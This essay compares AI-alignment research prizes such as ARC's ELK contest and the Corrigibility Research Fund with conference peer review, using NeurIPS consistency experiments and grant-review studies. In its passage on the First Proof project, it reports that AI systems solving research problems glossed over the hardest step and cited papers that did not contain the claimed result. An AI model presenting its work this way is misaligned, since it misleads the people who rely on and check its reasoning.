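In most alignment contests, a research group judges outsiders' work, whereas in peer review outsiders judge the group's work. For example, when ARC runs a contest, it looks for flaws in ideas submitted by people outside ARC, but if it sends a paper to a journal, an editor finds people outside ARC to look for flaws in the paper.

If the 2021 ELK document had gone through peer review, a referee could have objected that the worst-case standard was not worth the trouble, or that real models are unlikely to contain anything like a human simulator. ARC would have had to answer before an editor accepted the paper. In the contest, nobody would have had to reply to an entrant who made the same argument.

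Two sponsors, Christiano in 2018 and Open Philanthropy in 2023, invited criticism of their own views, but they also decided which criticisms won money. The equivalent in peer review would be an author who paid for the referee reports he found best and then decided whether to revise his paper. Open Philanthropy gave its largest award to a report that challenged its views, so its staff could recognise a serious objection, but no editor could require them to respond.

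### What the contests supplied

The contests supplied some of what peer review gives authors. The table omits the White-Box Estimation Challenge, where a computer does most of the judging.

| Contest | Who judged | Reasons | Chance to revise | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | The funder and two organisers | Short comments on winners, emails to some others | By entering a later round | Winning entries |
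| ELK prize | ARC's staff | Counterexamples to families covering about 90 percent of entries | Yes, through outlines sent before the deadline | Winning ideas, and entries that entrants posted |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Organisers and outside reviewers | Reviewers' comments | Yes, between two rounds | Winning datasets and a paper |
| AI Alignment Awards | Seven researchers from several organisations | Comments on the seven winners | Sometimes, by expanding a short entry | Winning entries |
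| AI Worldviews Contest | Open Philanthropy's staff | None published | No | Winning essays |

The contests' main weakness was that judges were not chosen independently. Sponsors judged the entries themselves or picked the people who did, and even the relatively broad panel for the AI Alignment Awards was criticized as too narrow. The Inverse Scaling Prize came closest to ordinary peer review, partly because outside reviewers could assess a plot of results without first learning a theory.

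ARC's judges were probably better than most referees at finding errors in individual proposals. A referee can write that a method seems unlikely to scale without explaining why, but the judges had to describe a world in which the proposal fails, which an entrant could then dispute. However, they looked for only one kind of error.

Conferences do better than contests at giving written reasons. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, 99.7 percent of submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors saw them, and authors had a week to respond. ARC's explanations covered families of proposals, so an entrant had to work out which family ARC had in mind, as P. did in the comments.

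Contests can guide revision better than peer review because they can give feedback before entrants have done most of the work. Akash Wasil explained that the AI Alignment Awards would often ask people with promising 500-word entries for a longer version, so that nobody spent weeks on experiments for an idea the judges thought hopeless. A journal referee usually sees a finished paper, when its authors are least willing to hear that they should have studied something else.

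Contests and peer review both publish less than they could. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them. An alignment contest that publishes only its winners is therefore not unusually secretive.

Peer-reviewed publication is also easier for outsiders to evaluate. A philosopher on a hiring committee would know what it means that *Philosophical Studies* accepted Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem, but would have to look up who ran and judged the AI Alignment Awards. Within AI alignment, the prize may have counted for as much as the paper.

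### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the results. Of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 percent.

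To see whether that is a lot, suppose two committees each accept a share p of papers at random. The chance that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. They therefore split on a share

2p(1 − p)

of the papers. With an acceptance rate of 25 percent, this comes to 37.5 percent. The real committees did better than that, but each still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

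The chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than 9,000 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 882 papers that went to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent expected by chance. On average, one committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had grown fivefold, but its decisions were about as arbitrary as before. Some authors replied in detail only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have added a little to the disagreement.

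The chairs then showed people who had handled the split papers what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of the responses, people said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Since so few reviewers were willing to say they were mistaken, it is less surprising that Open Philanthropy's judges reported little change in their views.

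Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They treat a reviewer's score as the sum of three parts:

y = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of the assessment that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous this reviewer is in general, and ε is this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs correct for generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

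Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to collect more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers can recognise weak papers but are poor at ranking good ones. This is a problem for prize contests, where judges spend much of their effort ranking good entries.

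Contests also award prizes to a smaller share of entries than conferences accept, and in the 2021 experiment the committees agreed less at lower acceptance rates. ARC gave its larger prizes to about 16 percent of proposals. If the NeurIPS committees had accepted 16 percent of papers, each would have rejected about 63 percent of the other's choices. If ARC's judging was no more consistent than that, a second set of judges would have given about 20 of the 32 prizes to different proposals.

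Open Philanthropy chose 6 of 135 essays, or 4 percent. The nearest comparison is the top 3 percent of NeurIPS papers, which the conference selects for talks or special mention. When two committees judged the same submissions, one chose 29 such papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. At that rate, a second panel would on average have picked fewer than one of the six winning essays.

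These figures use the consistency of peer review to estimate that of ARC's judging, which may have been much more consistent. ARC's judges had worked on the problem together for months and had a published list of counterexamples to judge by. But agreement among them would not show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees chose papers by the number of references each paper cites, their decisions would be consistent but wrong.

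### Unfamiliar ideas and overloaded judges

Adding judges to a contest reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a bias the judges share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for such biases by randomly assigning evaluators to grant proposals at a research university, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

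The second result matters here because a contest's sponsor is usually the expert closest to the problem. ARC's judges had invented the problem, so every entry was close to their expertise, and one would expect them to be strict. That might do little harm if they were equally strict with everyone. Also penalizing novelty would be worse, since new ideas are the main reason to ask outsiders. Nobody has tested whether either effect occurs in alignment contests.

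Having many submissions to review may strengthen a preference for familiar ideas. Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention*, studied more than 100,000 suggestions that outsiders had sent to over 900 organisations. Organisations ask outsiders for ideas they would not have had themselves, but the more suggestions these organisations had to deal with, the more they favoured familiar ones.

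Most of the 197 ELK proposals looked familiar to ARC, perhaps partly because tired readers grouped some unusual ones with the most similar familiar ones. The natural way to check would be to read the roughly 20 proposals that ARC did not place in any family, but ARC did not publish all the entries.

Peer review has the same trouble on a larger scale. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2021. In November 2025, Nature reported that about 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another leading machine learning conference, seemed to be written entirely by AI. The estimate warrants some caution because it came from Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI text. Even if the true share is half as large, many authors are receiving written reasons that no expert thought through.

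Contest judges are less tempted than peer reviewers to let a chatbot do the reading. A conference reviewer gains little from reading a stranger's paper carefully, while ARC was looking for ideas and colleagues and would have missed both if it had delegated the reading. AI causes a different problem for sponsors, because anyone can now use it to write a fluent entry in a few minutes.

Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund and works at MIRI, faced this problem when he judged grant applications. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), he counts obvious AI writing against an applicant, though he regrets that this hurts capable outsiders who do not know how to write a persuasive application. He is also suspicious of applicants who cite his work but don't seem to have read it, since an AI agent may have told them what he likes to hear. Publishing his criteria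 made it easier for applicants to do this, but he still thought the transparency was worth it.

### What agreement between judges would look like

None of the alignment contests discussed here seems to have published a measure of how much its judges agreed. ARC and Schukraft both acknowledged that the choice of winners was uncertain, but neither gave a number.

A sponsor could measure the consistency of its judging by having two people, or two panels, score the same entries without seeing each other's scores. The share of entries on which they agree is misleading when most entries lose. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review each of a set of duplicated papers, and they agreed on 77.0 percent of them. The average committee accepted 22.7 percent, so rejecting every paper would have matched its decisions on 77.3 percent. It is more informative to report how many winners the two judges had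 in common and how many they would have shared by chance.

The closest thing to such a test in alignment funding is Harms's comparison of his own grades with those of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on the same grant applications. Harms graded each application as very promising, promising or not promising, then gave Claude 93 of them with a draft of his method. Claude gave the same grade as Harms 73 percent of the time. Harms noted that grading every application "not promising" would have matched his grades more often.

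The rock does a little worse than Claude if the only question is whether an application is promising at all. Harms thought about 25 percent were, so the rock would disagree with him on that share, while Claude disagreed with him on 21 percent. Based on his table, two judges who called as many applications promising as Harms and Claude did, but picked them at random, would have disagreed on about 36 percent. Harms and Claude therefore disagreed about 40 percent less often than they would have by chance, compared with 35 percent less often for the NeurIPS committees.

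Even so, this does not measure agreement between independent judges, because Claude was following Harms's instructions and could see some of his replies to applicants. The more useful result is that in about 13 percent of all cases, Harms looked again after a disagreement and adopted Claude's view. This suggests that a careful reader will change a fair number of verdicts when prompted to read a second time.

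A contest would need to judge many entries twice to measure agreement on winners. In 2014 the first committee accepted 43 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence put the standard error on the share of these that the second committee rejected at about 8 percentage points. ARC awarded 32 larger prizes, so its estimate would have been slightly less precise even if it had judged all 197 proposals twice.

Comparing two judges' scores takes less work than comparing their choices of winners, because every entry contributes to the result. If two judges scored 50 entries and their scores had a correlation of 0.55, as in the 2014 experiment, the standard error would be about 0.12. That would be enough to tell a fairly reliable process from one close to random. At two hours an entry, the second judge would need 100 hours.

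### Arrangements that combine the two

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems since 2000, and it leaves most of the checking to other people. It doesn't accept entries. It considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted the result.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far awarded one Millennium Prize, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years checking it and published the details, and the institute offered him the prize in 2010, which he declined. The institute's waiting period before an award gave critics time to look for mistakes, and the proof's fame motivated them to do so.

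An alignment sponsor can delay judging, but the delay won't make it certain whether an entry is correct. If ARC had waited until 2024 to judge its entries, it still would not have known whether any of them solved ELK, though it could have seen which ideas researchers were still using. It would also have lost most of the benefit to recruitment, because a student deciding on a career can't wait two years to hear whether their idea was any good.

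First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, used a process much closer to a journal's. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and ran four AI systems on them. Thirty expert mathematicians graded the 39 resulting solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026.

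The editors gave each solution an animal name so that referees did not know which system had written it. At least two experts in the field reported on each solution. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to reach their own judgments. They used four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and reject. An editorial board then read the reports and settled on one verdict.

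Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to make the correction without checking it. If so, the revision was minor. Contest judges could use a similar rule instead of relying on a vague sense of how serious a flaw is, since two judges could answer such a question separately and compare their answers.

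Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Referees repeatedly noticed that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but explained the hardest one only briefly, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the cited result. An essay judge who looks mainly for clarity and thoroughness could easily miss this flaw.

Abouzaid and colleagues published the problems, the solutions, the referee reports and the editors' reasons, which is more than any of the alignment contests judged by panels has published. Their process was not entirely independent. The people who wrote the problems suggested the referees, and First Proof accepted donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the systems it tested. First Proof spent this money on the problems and the grading and paid none of it to its board. The animal names also made it harder for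 a referee to favour a donor.

A large alignment contest would be hard to referee this way. Two reports on each of ARC's 197 proposals would have meant 394 reports. At the workload of the First Proof referees, that could have taken up to 150 people, and probably fewer than 150 people understood ELK well enough in 2022. First Proof also had the advantage that mathematicians largely agree on what a correct proof is.

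The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for finished work but has no judging panel. Harms chose the winners. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, his choices are formally recommendations, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses the fund, has the final say. The fund gave out $27,000 in prizes in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, when it had planned to give $40,000. It planned to award at least another $60,000 in mid-December, and those prizes were not yet due as of October 2026.

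Researchers do not apply for these prizes. Harms watches forums and preprints for good work and asks people to tell him about it, so he can easily miss a paper that nobody mentions. He won't give money to himself, his family or anyone at MIRI. This prevents the most obvious kind of favouritism, but it also excludes the organisation that did much of the early work on corrigibility.

The judge's own views still matter a great deal. He wants work that could influence the AI systems companies actually build, and he is less likely to reward anything that makes corrigibility look too safe. But he welcomes work on the risks of corrigibility and arguments that his own account of it is wrong. Researchers can also win more than once for the same work, perhaps in later years. This is a simple substitute for the Clay waiting period because the fund can increase a reward once a result's value is clearer.

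In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms reports awarding $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and says many others deserved money. He thinks an applicant's identity is often better evidence than the application, which is the opposite of anonymous review. He may be right about fraud, but he acknowledges that judging people by reputation makes a field insular. The judge of a retrospective prize has less need to rely on reputation, because the work is already there to read.

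### What an alignment contest could adopt

The easiest improvement would be to have a second judge score a random sample of entries and to publish how far the two agreed. Losing entrants would then know how much to read into the result. Beygelzimer and colleagues advise authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, and they support this with their finding that a second committee accepts 14.9 percent of rejected papers. ARC gave its entrants similar advice without a figure to support it.

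A sponsor that hopes to learn about its own agenda needs outside judges more than it needs a larger panel. It could have its own staff judge the ordinary entries and send any entry that disputes the problem itself to two or three judges chosen by an outsider, such as a journal editor or another funder. Few entries would do this, so the cost would be small. The sponsor would also have to promise to respond publicly to any objection these judges considered serious.

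Other features suit some contests better than others:

- Hiding entrants' names makes sense for short entries by newcomers, though not for full research papers.
- Publishing every entry with the judges' reasons would help outsiders most, but some people would rather not have a failed idea online under their name. NeurIPS lets authors of rejected papers decide, and a contest could do the same.
- A sponsor could pay part of the prize at once and keep the rest for whichever entries still look valuable after a year or two. Entrants would have to trust the sponsor to still be there, and the AI Alignment Prize lasted little more than a year.
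- The organisers could write down beforehand how hard they think the problem is and why. First Proof had its problem authors do this, which made it possible to compare their expectations with the results.

A contest that exists mainly to find promising people can do without most of this.

### Forum comments as review

Some researchers would say that comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are already a form of peer review for alignment, and that they work better for this field than journals. Comments arrive within days, anyone can read them, and readers can judge the authors' replies. P.'s challenge to ARC's judging was a forum comment, as was the critique of ARC's agenda that someone at ARC praised highly.

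Comments can also improve a contest while it is still running. For example, Wasil explained the 500-word entries in reply to Holtman's objections, and Holtman answered that the explanation made the AI Alignment Awards look less weird and more useful. A journal would have published Holtman's objections after the contest had closed, if at all.

As a slower check, LessWrong users also review and vote on older posts each year, hoping to judge their lasting value better than early votes do. An automated comment under *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* links to a prediction market on whether that post will make the top fifty. The annual vote measures what users value, which may differ from what is correct, but it gets them to reconsider posts after the initial excitement has passed.

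The main limit of forum comments is that nobody has to write them. A journal editor finds two or three people who know the subject and keeps asking until they report. On a forum, a well-known author gets detailed replies and a beginner may get none. Length also puts readers off, as Raemon found with the entries to the first prize.

Nobody has to settle an argument on a forum either, whereas a good journal editor would have asked ARC to decide on P.'s objection. Most commenters share the field's assumptions, because people who think the whole subject is misguided rarely read the forum.
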